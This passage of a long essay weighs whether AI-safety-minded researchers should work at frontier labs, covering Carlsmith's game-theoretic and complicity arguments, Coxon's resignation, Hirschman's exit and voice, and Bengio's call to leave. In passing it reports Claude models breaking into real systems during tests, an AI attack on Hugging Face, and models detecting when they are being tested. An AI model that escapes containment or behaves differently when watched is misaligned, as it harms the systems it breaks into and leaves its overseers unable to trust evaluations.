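In an earlier essay, *Can you control the past*, Carlsmith considered a computer program that plays such a game against a perfect copy of itself. Neither can affect the other, but they are bound to make the same choice. The program therefore gets 3 if it holds back and 1 if it races, and he thinks it should hold back. Real rivals are less alike, so their choices may differ. If *c* is the chance that the rival's choice matches yours, holding back is worth 3*c* on average and racing is worth *c* + 4(1 − *c*), so holding back is better when *c* is above two-thirds.

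Carlsmith rejects the argument that Anthropic should stop now because it would want every company to do the same. He says that some competitors, and some people who might enter the race, have said they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Their choices don't depend on the kind of reasoning Anthropic would be using, so Anthropic can't treat its own choice as a guide to theirs. Against such a rival, Anthropic is in the right-hand column of the table whether or not it stops, and it does better by continuing (1) than by stopping (0).

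The strength of this reply depends on how close the reckless competitors are, and Carlsmith doesn't name them. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would need a little over two years to catch up if the leaders paused. The cautious companies could therefore gain two years by stopping together, even if one competitor that far behind refused, but they would gain almost nothing if the one refusing were already at the front.

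The reply is also about companies, and a person deciding whether to take a job is in a different position. The people whose choices most resemble Carlsmith's are other researchers worried about AI, and few of them would go ahead regardless of the risk. If they all conclude that Anthropic is the best place for someone like them, governments and nonprofits will be short of such people, and those at Anthropic may become reluctant to criticise it. Carlsmith recognises this concentration of talent as a real problem and writes that he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to it. They shouldn't necessarily all refuse, because an Anthropic without safety researchers might carry on. But each of them should want a policy that sends some of them elsewhere, and those who join Anthropic should have a good reason for not going elsewhere themselves.

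### A more hopeful game

In the March 2026 essay, Carlsmith argues that the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, because rushing alone could still get you killed. In his hypothetical example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first and 60% if the other does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%.

Suppose you value a future led by your country at 100, a shared one at 80, one led by the rival at 60 and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. Your expected results are as follows.

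| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 72 | 24 |
| You rush | 50 | 37 |

You now do best by doing what your rival does, whether that is holding back or rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Rushing while the rival holds back is better only if a future led by your country is worth more than 1.8 times as much as a shared one.

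Carlsmith concludes that predictions about the other side can be self-fulfilling. A government that announces that China will never slow down, and speeds up as a result, gives China a reason to speed up too. He again makes an exception for people who don't believe in the danger and would rush anyway. A reckless rival is usually a reason to continue, but Carlsmith notes that a second rushed project can add a risk of its own, in which case holding back may be right. In the example, this would require the second project to destroy about 35% of the futures that would otherwise have survived.

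### Is he complicit?

Carlsmith could be right about all of this and still be complicit, if what Anthropic does is wrong. Philosophers disagree about what complicity requires.

In a lecture described in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the American philosopher Christopher Kutz begins with two assumptions that most people share: that a person is accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled it. If both are true, a large group can do something terrible without any member being accountable. In the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, for example, so many airmen took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had not taken part.

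Kutz instead holds people accountable for what they intentionally take part in, whether or not their own part changed the result. On this view, Carlsmith can't excuse himself by pointing out that someone else would have written Claude's constitution. He could say he means to take part only in making AI safer, not in the race. But *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) extends Kutz's principle to people who knowingly take part in a collective harm, as Carlsmith does.

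Lepora and Goodin (2013) define complicity broadly in *On Complicity and Compromise*. A person is complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrongdoing and know, or should have known, that they are doing so, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of online notes, gives the example of a researcher who develops better facial recognition. How serious the complicity is depends partly on how essential, central, close and irreversible the contribution was, according to a review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*. But Lepora and Goodin also think a complicit act can be right, all things considered, if it is the only way to achieve some greater good.

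This account fits Carlsmith better, because it lets him admit that he is contributing to something dangerous and still defend the decision. It also sets a higher standard than he does, because it requires that joining be the only way to help. He writes only that working at Anthropic "might be the best way I can help". He comes close to meeting the higher standard for the task of shaping Claude, since Anthropic alone decides what Claude's constitution contains. He doesn't meet it for the broader aim of reducing the risk from AI, because there are many other ways to do that.

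He could also deny that Anthropic is doing wrong. He believes that nobody should be in a position to impose this risk, but also that Anthropic needn't shut down while others continue. These beliefs are compatible if governments are mainly at fault for allowing the race. The position is still slightly awkward, since a company isn't entitled to endanger people just because nobody has forbidden it.

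### Safety work and capabilities work

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, that it is reasonable to do safety work at a lab, provided you have checked that the work is genuine and won't in effect advance capabilities. He added that anyone considering a job at Anthropic should be ready to leave immediately if asked to do something that isn't good.

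He was much harsher about capabilities research. He estimated that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, were pushing the frontier forward in actively dangerous ways, and he advised, "Do not be one of those people." He thinks it "indefensible and insane" for someone who shares his fear of extinction to take such a job for influence or a better CV. He accepts that people who disagree with him about the danger may be acting in good faith. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that advisers he trusts disagree completely, and that some think it insane for worried people to turn down almost any role at a leading lab.

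Mowshowitz is right that the difference between capabilities and safety work matters. By Lepora and Goodin's measures, a capabilities researcher contributes directly to the dangerous system, while a safety researcher contributes mostly by helping the company succeed. A worried person who takes a capabilities job has to rely almost entirely on future influence to make up for the harm their work does in the meantime.

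A safety researcher's job title doesn't reliably show whether their work will speed up AI capabilities. Safety researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped companies sell chatbots. A well-designed character for Claude may also help Anthropic sell it. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too wary of safety work that speeds up capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides.

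A useful test is whether a company that cared nothing for safety would pay for the same work. Such a company would pay someone to make Claude reliable and agreeable, but probably not to find out whether Claude is secretly deceiving its makers. Carlsmith's job seems to include both kinds of work. In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Herlinde Pauer-Studer argues that a person can be complicit because their professional role depends on an organisation's principles. This suggests that every role at Anthropic involves some complicity, since Carlsmith could not help design Claude's character if Anthropic didn't build Claude.

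### What readers objected to

One commenter wrote that Carlsmith's essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused him of using convoluted reasoning to justify taking the job. Another replied that Carlsmith judges the strength of the objections differently.

Carlsmith's admissions are consistent with his decision to join. Someone who thinks a factory may explode has a good reason to become its safety inspector. A greater danger lets a good inspector do more, but it also makes it worse to help keep the factory open, and Carlsmith, unlike some inspectors, can't close it. His double-digit estimate therefore makes the decision more important without settling whether he should have joined. His choice is easier to defend than that of de Garis, who believed his own work added to the danger and warned people about it. Carlsmith expects his work to reduce the danger,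 so he doesn't rely on the warning to excuse it.

The same critic suggested Carlsmith oppose Anthropic from outside, as a lobbyist, diplomat or public advocate for an international treaty. Carlsmith supports capability restraint, but he doesn't think people worried about AI should work only on that. Many forms of restraint are meant to give researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, and somebody has to do that work. He adds that companies can promote restraint themselves by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation.

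Benton (2026), who has similar fears, left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he made the move because competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Carlsmith also worries about competition, so they disagree mainly about where a person can do the most good. An engineer who needs access to unreleased models has a strong reason to work inside a lab, but Carlsmith was already known for explaining AI risk in public, which he could do from anywhere. The argument for staying outside therefore applies to him more than to most people.

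Readers also worried about his shares in the company. Someone who helps decide how Claude should behave may one day have to say that a model isn't fit to release, and would lose money by saying so. In the discussion that followed, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider later, because he could donate the money, help his family or pay for his own projects.

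A colleague at Anthropic said that he rarely thought about the value of his shares. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, which is surely correct. Others pointed out that employees who argue for caution against their own financial interest may be more persuasive to colleagues, but nobody can know how many have kept quiet because of the money.

Giving up the shares wouldn't remove the influence of colleagues, which may well be stronger. Mowshowitz doubts that people who join such companies can resist it: "you are not going to leave three years later as the same person".

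### His precautions

Carlsmith took several precautions against this kind of pressure:

- **Writing.** Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely on anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informed.
- **Money.** He intends to live so that he can comfortably afford to leave, and to see his shares fall.
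- **Opinions.** He had published his main views before he joined, and plans to keep talking to people who hold different ones.
- **Endorsement.** He listed things Anthropic had done that he disliked, such as its past use of secret agreements not to criticise the company, so that nobody would mistake his joining for full approval.
- **Leaving.** If he can't write as much or as openly as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. If he decides that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and go.

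These are better than most people's, and anyone taking a similar job could copy them. But none of his specific reasons for leaving depends on how dangerously Anthropic behaves. If he leaves, he expects it will most likely be for more valuable work elsewhere. He believes a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked what conditions would make that right, but the essay doesn't specify any. Three months after he joined, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training more capable models even if other companies did not. Rotblat hesitated to leave even though he had a clear condition for leaving, and a researcher with a vaguer condition will find it easier to stay.

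### What he has written since

The promise about writing is the easiest to check. By the end of July 2026, *Joe Carlsmith's Substack* listed four pieces published since he started work in mid-November. Two were transcripts of talks, and none was published after 9 April. He may just have been busy, as he had predicted.

The March 2026 essay is better evidence that he can still speak freely. Carlsmith argued in it that the law should forbid companies from taking meaningful risks with everyone's lives unless a neutral third party certifies that they meet clear safety standards. He called this "vastly more than AI companies currently need to do". He also supported building the means to slow AI development internationally. In reply to Bostrom's argument for launching now, he estimated that a delay is worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. His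 estimate uses the same death rate, about 0.75% a year, that weakens Bostrom's argument. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for at least a few years.

Much of the essay covers what could go wrong with restraint. One country might gain too much power by enforcing it, authoritarian states might catch up, and rivals might be unwilling to share the secrets that inspectors would need. These problems are real, and he had raised the danger of concentrated power before he joined Anthropic. Still, AI companies have an interest in emphasising such problems, so a suspicious reader could suspect that his employer has influenced him. He had also refused to promise that his views would never move closer to those of his colleagues, since they might turn out to be right about something.

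In 2025, two weeks before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that part of him was excited and another part felt heavier. He was about to help choose the values of minds that might become more capable than any person and might themselves deserve moral consideration. He wrote that this "is not a game humanity is ready to play."

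## Jacob Coxon: resigning from Anthropic, and colleagues who stayed

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic while believing that no company should be building superintelligence yet. Jacob Coxon came to believe much the same thing and left Anthropic after four months. Coxon was a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. He had done this kind of capabilities research for three years, mostly at OpenAI.

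On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X, which Revkin (2026) reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. He said they were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends.

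Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company.

### What changed Coxon's mind

In October, New York Magazine published interviews with Coxon and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) summarised them in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. Coxon recalled that when he started at OpenAI in 2023, the job felt like any other mathematical research. He knew the industry was important, but thought he could leave philosophy and strategy to other people.

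By the summer of 2026 he was afraid of the models Anthropic was about to train, or at least the ones after those. Researchers still had to give existing models ideas and watch them closely. He expected that a model would soon have ideas as good as the researchers' own, and that people might just tell it to do good research and let it run.

Coxon made up his mind to resign because of a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year. As he remembers it, some of the people present no longer expected regulation to arrive in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He had always assumed that by the time superintelligence was close, all of society would be taking it seriously. He decided that he didn't want to take part and that he would more or less tell people why, though he had no idea what he would do after he left.

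By "not acting responsibly", Coxon seems to mean that the whole project is irresponsible at this speed, even if everyone working on it is careful. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that models now routinely detect when people are testing them, which means that a good test result may only show how a model behaves when it detects a test.

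Coxon wrote that trying to "speedrun alignment", or solve it in a hurry, "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". This is a good reply to Anthropic's version of the race argument. Coxon only has to show that Anthropic can't be extremely confident that the United States and China will fail to agree to slow down, and hardly anyone can be that confident about what two governments will do over several years.

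It seems fair to ask more of people whose own actions could kill everyone than of people like him who ask them to wait, even though a badly enforced ban might let somebody worse build superintelligence.

Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that he disagreed with Anthropic's leaders specifically about whether the two countries could ever negotiate an alternative to the race. He told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. Jeff Wu, who spent six years at OpenAI and then worked at Anthropic, gave New York Magazine a similar account. He said that both companies keep building, but OpenAI dwells on the benefits and so has to play down the worst risks, while Anthropic dwells on the risks and so needs its rivals to be villains.

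A week after resigning, Coxon added that Anthropic had "largely initiated" the race toward AI that improves itself, and that OpenAI had dropped projects such as its video generator Sora to keep up. If he is right, Anthropic has sped up its rivals more than Amodei acknowledges when he defends the company. Coxon worked at both companies, but only briefly at Anthropic, and he is partly guessing at OpenAI's motives.

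He also claimed that "if we go slower we can take risk to 0%", which is too strong. Going slower would give researchers more time to solve alignment, but it can't guarantee that they will.

### Hubinger and Marks

Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a reply to Coxon that began "Jacob is correct here" and is quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best" but still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

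This is a weak defence of Anthropic, because a company can try its best at something nobody should attempt. But Hubinger can defend his own job without defending the company's decisions. If nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, Anthropic has a reason to stop training more capable models, but Hubinger still has a reason to keep working, because somebody should be looking for a plan and that is his job.

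Coxon couldn't say the same, because his job was to make the models more capable. He could have asked to move to safety research. By his own account, Anthropic's staff call themselves "ants" and willingly take duller, lower-status jobs when the mission needs it. But a move would only have dealt with objections to his own tasks, and he objected to the company's plan.

Marks said in a post, written in a personal capacity, that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years, and that senior staff are generally the most worried. He said developers continue because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and the belief that they are racing against less responsible developers.

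Marks wrote that researchers can nudge AIs toward better behaviour but have no method that reliably aligns them. "Insofar as there is a plan", it is to make AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Many staff "desperately want to slow down", which is why he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely.

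Marks mentions the money first, which is refreshing. Commercial incentives explain why companies continue but don't justify it, and he doesn't suggest otherwise. The plan he describes is fragile, since a hidden fault in one generation of AI could pass to every later one. His reason for staying is sound only if his research prevents more harm than he causes by helping Anthropic succeed. Hoping that it does is a reason to try the job and to check from time to time whether it does.

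### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes them put off leaving and try voice first.

One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained the loudest.

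Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of about 30 staff working on the safety of human-level AI remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." Each departure may have been reasonable, but together they left the remaining safety staff with fewer allies, which is a good reason for people like Hubinger to stay.

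Staying only helps if someone listens. Kokotajlo told New York Magazine that OpenAI's leaders were very good at hearing everyone's opinion, agreeing with it and then doing nothing. Hirschman saw the same thing in the American government during the Vietnam War. Officials who doubted the war settled into the role of dissenter and felt that they had done their duty by objecting. Their objections were easy to discount because everyone knew in advance what they would say. Coxon described something similar at Anthropic, where you could tell someone on a call that you thought they were about to bring the world to ruin, as long as you were polite, and the call would then end.

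Kokotajlo, who put the chance that AI destroys or severely harms humanity at 70%, left because he "lost hope that they would act responsibly" (New York Post, 2024). He has since described the companies' reasoning as a kind of moral debt. A company gains money and influence by making a technology it admits is dangerous, and promises to use that influence for good later. As long as a competitor is still developing the technology, the company can put off keeping its promise.

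Hirschman described how this happens to individuals. When an organisation does increasing public harm, its members become more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst, so leaving gets harder even as the reasons to leave grow. Hubinger and Marks should take this as a warning. It doesn't show that they are wrong, because people who stay sometimes do prevent the worst.

Hirschman also saw that people can leave an organization and still be affected by what it does. A passenger who gives up on the railway no longer suffers from it, but Coxon is as exposed to superintelligence as he was before he resigned. Leaving quietly would have eased his conscience but achieved little else. Someone in his position has good reason to resign publicly and keep arguing from outside.

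Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence, combined exit and voice when he resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, as Wu did that year and Coxon did later. Moving to a more careful competitor punishes the first company, but the researcher is still taking part in the race. The NZ Herald reported that the departures of Leike and Ilya Sutskever prompted other former employees to speak out, including William Saunders, who said he hadn't signed up to put things into the world and fix them afterward.

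Mrinank Sharma led research on safeguards at Anthropic until February 2026. In his resignation letter, quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*, he warned that the world was "in peril" from a series of interconnected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that he hoped to study poetry. Someone can resign for the sake of their own integrity without owing anyone a list of demands, but nobody at Anthropic could have told from the letter what he wanted the company to change.

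Some of the people New York Magazine interviewed left for reasons other than fear of extinction, such as objections to military work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, worried about how painful the change in people's jobs would be. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research there, founded AVERI to audit AI companies, on the principle that they shouldn't assess themselves. Because the interviews covered eight people who left, they don't show how many of their colleagues had equally good reasons to stay.

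Employees who voice concerns can also lose their jobs. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 9 October 2026 for what the company called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

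Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing what the researchers sent. A company does need to protect some secrets, even from evaluators. But outside evaluation depends on staff who feel free to talk. After three colleagues lost their jobs in the dispute, the remaining staff will probably be more careful about what they tell METR, whoever was right.

Employees' threats to resign may also carry less weight over time. According to Slashdot, a researcher who had recently left a top AI company told CNN that staff will lose much of their bargaining power once models can do the work as well as people. The replaceability argument would then be stronger than ever, because the company could replace a researcher who resigned with a copy of its own model. This prospect gives anyone who plans to object a reason to do so soon.

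### What his resignation achieved

Coxon's first post had 169 million views on X by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. paddo thinks the difference lies in the replies, because this time current staff confirmed what Coxon had said.

There are other explanations. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face had just given the public a concrete example of AI going wrong, and that people were already uneasy about data centres and jobs. Coxon had also planned the publicity, and the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. Such planning is reasonable for someone who resigns in order to be heard, but it makes the comparison with Sharma less straightforward.

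Zvi Mowshowitz called the reaction a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves voice it because others have. Ten employees might share the same fear but differ in how many people must speak before they will. If the first needs nobody, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on, all ten will end up speaking. If the second needs two people instead of one, only the first will speak, even though all ten are just as afraid. So one resignation can have a large effect or almost none, depending on small differences in how ready others are to follow.

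This makes it hard to know how much credit Coxon deserves. Other people had already made his colleagues more willing to speak, and if he had kept quiet, someone else might have set off the same reaction a few weeks later.

| What happened | When | Coxon's likely part in it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,300 lab employees ask for tools to slow AI development | July | None |
| OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that the world is unprepared | 7 September | None |
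| Hubinger and Marks confirm the fear | 8–9 September | Large, because they were replying to him |
| Senator Bernie Sanders promises a bill to pause AI development | 9 September | Small |
| Amodei publishes his plan to slow down | 12 September | Perhaps the timing |
| Amodei says he agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees | 13 September | Large |
| Altman and Musk accept Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators | By 16 September | Indirect |

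The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) shows that Sanders had proposed a law against superintelligent models before Coxon resigned. Amodei had probably begun his essay, a detailed plan, before 8 September.

paddo argues that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models while Amodei ruled out halting. That is a little harsh, since letting outsiders watch the work from within is a real concession. But the training went on. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that OpenAI had started on 28 August to train a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. It told reporters so on the day Coxon resigned.

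Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) asks whether everyone would have been better off if Coxon had kept raising his concerns inside the company. They probably would not have been, because he had been at Anthropic for four months, he wasn't senior, and the people who set its plans had heard the arguments for international cooperation and didn't believe them. Hubinger, who stayed, would give up far more influence by leaving. His public statement also carried weight because he still worked there, so nobody could call him a disgruntled former employee. He made it in response to Coxon's resignation, and it made Coxon harder to dismiss. The warning would probably have been weaker if both had stayed, and perhaps also if both had left.

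Anthropic can hire someone else to do pretraining. In the worked example about replaceability, a researcher's contribution added 8,000 expected deaths, or 400 if a replacement would have done 95% of the same work. By resigning quietly, she prevents those 400. Suppose she resigns publicly instead, and this raises the chance of an effective slowdown by one in 10,000. If such a slowdown would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, her public resignation prevents about 40,000 more expected deaths, a hundred times as many as stopping work does.

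These numbers are invented, and the effect could go the other way if the outcry led to a bad law or made people ignore the next warning. Still, the value of a resignation like Coxon's seems to come almost entirely from what other people do after hearing about it. Hardly anyone hears about most resignations. Rotblat obeyed an order to keep his reasons to himself, and no colleague is known to have followed him.

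Coxon seems to have understood this. In the last of his posts, he asked other lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has told lab researchers to resign, but Coxon didn't. A company would find it much harder to replace a large group of current researchers who make a demand together than one person who leaves.

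### Is the fear marketing?

Critics have long suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Axios reports that critics accuse the companies of wanting to raise their valuations and to get regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. The suspicion is understandable, because in September both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

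The claim that people talk about extinction to raise AI companies' valuations fits Coxon badly. Anthropic's employees own none of their shares until they have stayed six months, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still has his OpenAI shares, and could profit from them if talk of extinction pushes up the price of AI companies. But he also suggested that the world might need a ban on improving AI models, which would presumably be terrible for those shares.

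Giving up money is decent evidence that a person is sincere. It is weaker evidence of how sincere Coxon is, because he kept shares in a company where he had already worked, which made it easier to give up a payout that required two more months of work. It is not evidence that he is right, since people have given up far more for false beliefs.

Keeping one's shares doesn't prove insincerity either. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he "would burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance that humanity survives. This is easy to say, because nothing he does with his shares would improve the odds that much. But it is also believable, since one percentage point would mean 80 million fewer expected deaths.

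Coxon says that executives express stronger fears in private than they do to the press. If that is true, it is the opposite of what one would expect from a marketing campaign. Axios adds that its reporters spoke to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly spooked. Even if the fears are sincere, a company can still profit from them.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball accepts that the builders may now believe their own story, but objects that the industry has imposed it on everyone else. He complains that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best, and that hardly anyone has asked where the claims come from.

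He is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on human extinction. The dozens of worried researchers also aren't independent witnesses, because they work together and go to the same parties. One of them says you can't spend more than a few hours at these parties without hearing about the danger.

But Ball's own history of the idea weakens his argument. He mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the same warning earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares run a nonprofit and want to stop the race to superintelligence altogether. The industry can hardly have imposed a story that it largely took from outsiders. Even if it had, that wouldn't tell us whether the story is true.

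Forlini complained that Coxon produced no e-mails as proof, named no leaders who should go and proposed no law. Some of this criticism is misplaced, because Coxon wasn't accusing anyone of hiding misconduct, and he did suggest agreements between companies and possibly a ban. Still, he could have said which oversight steps he expected Anthropic to skip, so that outsiders could check whether it did.

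Another worry is that talk of extinction distracts from problems people can already address. Hall interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dinaburg said that the recent break-ins by AI models "have generally been security incidents". He thinks better security is a more attainable starting point than alignment, which he admits looks harder than his own field. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less calm, because existing defences were designed for human attackers, not 10,000 AI agents working together.

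Anthropic's account of its incidents has changed. In July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems three times during tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it called these mostly operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Secure containment would have prevented all four break-ins, as Dinaburg would expect, but it wouldn't have changed how the models behaved when containment failed.

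Security work and work on extinction risk therefore overlap a good deal, and better containment and oversight would help with both. The charge of distraction is fairer about jobs. Asked whether mass unemployment was the more pressing threat, Coxon replied that it "would be a brief preliminary to deadly superintelligence". If he is wrong about the timing, mass unemployment could last for decades, and the people living through it would need help that his answer doesn't address.

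## Yoshua Bengio: admitting motivated reasoning and asking others to leave

Unlike Jacob Coxon, Yoshua Bengio has asked researchers at the frontier labs to resign. He is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. On 8 October 2026 the news site Transformer published his open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". In it, Bengio (2026) also admitted that he had dismissed the danger for years because he needed to.

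### What Bengio says about himself

Bengio writes that for a long time he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe. He couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find a fix in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, which means believing something because it is comfortable or profitable rather than because the evidence supports it.

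Bengio changed course after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The field was much closer than he had assumed to systems that nobody knew how to control, and he found it unbearable to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance. By the end of May 2023 he had put his name first on an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported that he felt "lost".

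Hinton changed his mind at about the same time, but he says he hadn't been very aware of the risks before. Bengio says he had heard the arguments and pushed them away, which is a more serious admission.

Bengio may be too hard on himself. People who change their minds often find their old opinion baffling and blame it on a weakness of character. In 2015 neural networks could label photographs and translate sentences rather badly, and a well-informed person could honestly have thought that extinction was a problem for another century. But Bengio remembers being uncomfortable, which supports his account, because an honest mistake about a distant danger wouldn't have been hard to face.

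### What the letter asks

Bengio argues that no company or country is ready to build superintelligence safely, and he doesn't expect enough regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it. He rejects the claim that the United States must build it before China does, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He thinks safety work inside the companies slows the race too little, because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He concludes that anyone who puts safety first should leave.

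He says he isn't judging those who stay, and he grants that having far more information and resources than the public is a good reason to stay. This fits poorly with his conclusion. If people who "truly prioritize safety" leave, those who remain presumably don't, which is a judgement even if he doesn't intend one. He also writes that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out his own research too, since nobody can show that a new kind of AI carries no risk.

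Bengio invites the people he wants to leave to join LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025. It builds "honest" AI away from commercial pressure and started with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2025). LawZero's central model would have no goals of its own and would only predict truthfully how the world works. Other people could then use it to check the actions of more dangerous systems. According to the letter, Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work, but LawZero lacked time and "people like you".

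So the letter is partly a job advertisement. Bengio doesn't hide this, and a founder who believes his project could prevent a catastrophe would naturally want to recruit for it. He describes LawZero as setting its own pace and answering to no shareholders. OpenAI's founders said much the same in 2015, when OpenAI was also a nonprofit that distrusted the leading AI developers. LawZero may turn out better because its design is different, but few experts share Bengio's confidence in that design. Fortune (2026) found him newly optimistic about it in January. Bengio says he once believed what let him carry on with research he loved. He is again doing research he loves, and has "never been more confident" that it will work out. He may be right, but his past reasoning gives readers a reason to check his claims.

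### Replies to the call to leave

A month earlier, Hubinger and Marks had given the obvious reason to stay, that somebody has to work out how to align AI. Others who defend staying fear that the people who care most would leave, as happened with Hirschman's railway, while the company would slow down by only perhaps 1%. The company could also still tell politicians that it has a large safety team by counting the engineers who make its chatbots more reliable.

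These replies work better for safety researchers who need access to unreleased models than for people who make models more capable. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay from the year before, makes no such distinction and answers "No" to every engineer who asks whether to work at a frontier lab, arguing that a lab mainly produces faster progress towards machines that nobody can align. That is a good argument against strengthening a lab on average, but a particular employee can differ from the average, as Joe Carlsmith pointed out about his own case.

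Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about six weeks before the letter, took a middle course by going to an outside evaluator. He thinks luck is partly why Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. If so, outsiders who can inspect every company may be more useful than another careful person inside one of them.

One response to the problem came from a former colleague of his, Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team that built tools for its researchers, and quit in the late summer of 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) asks Anthropic's staff to question their beliefs about competitors, but doesn't ask them to resign. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is now in an extraordinary position to do good if its staff can learn to trust other companies enough to slow down together.

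### How a comfortable belief can win

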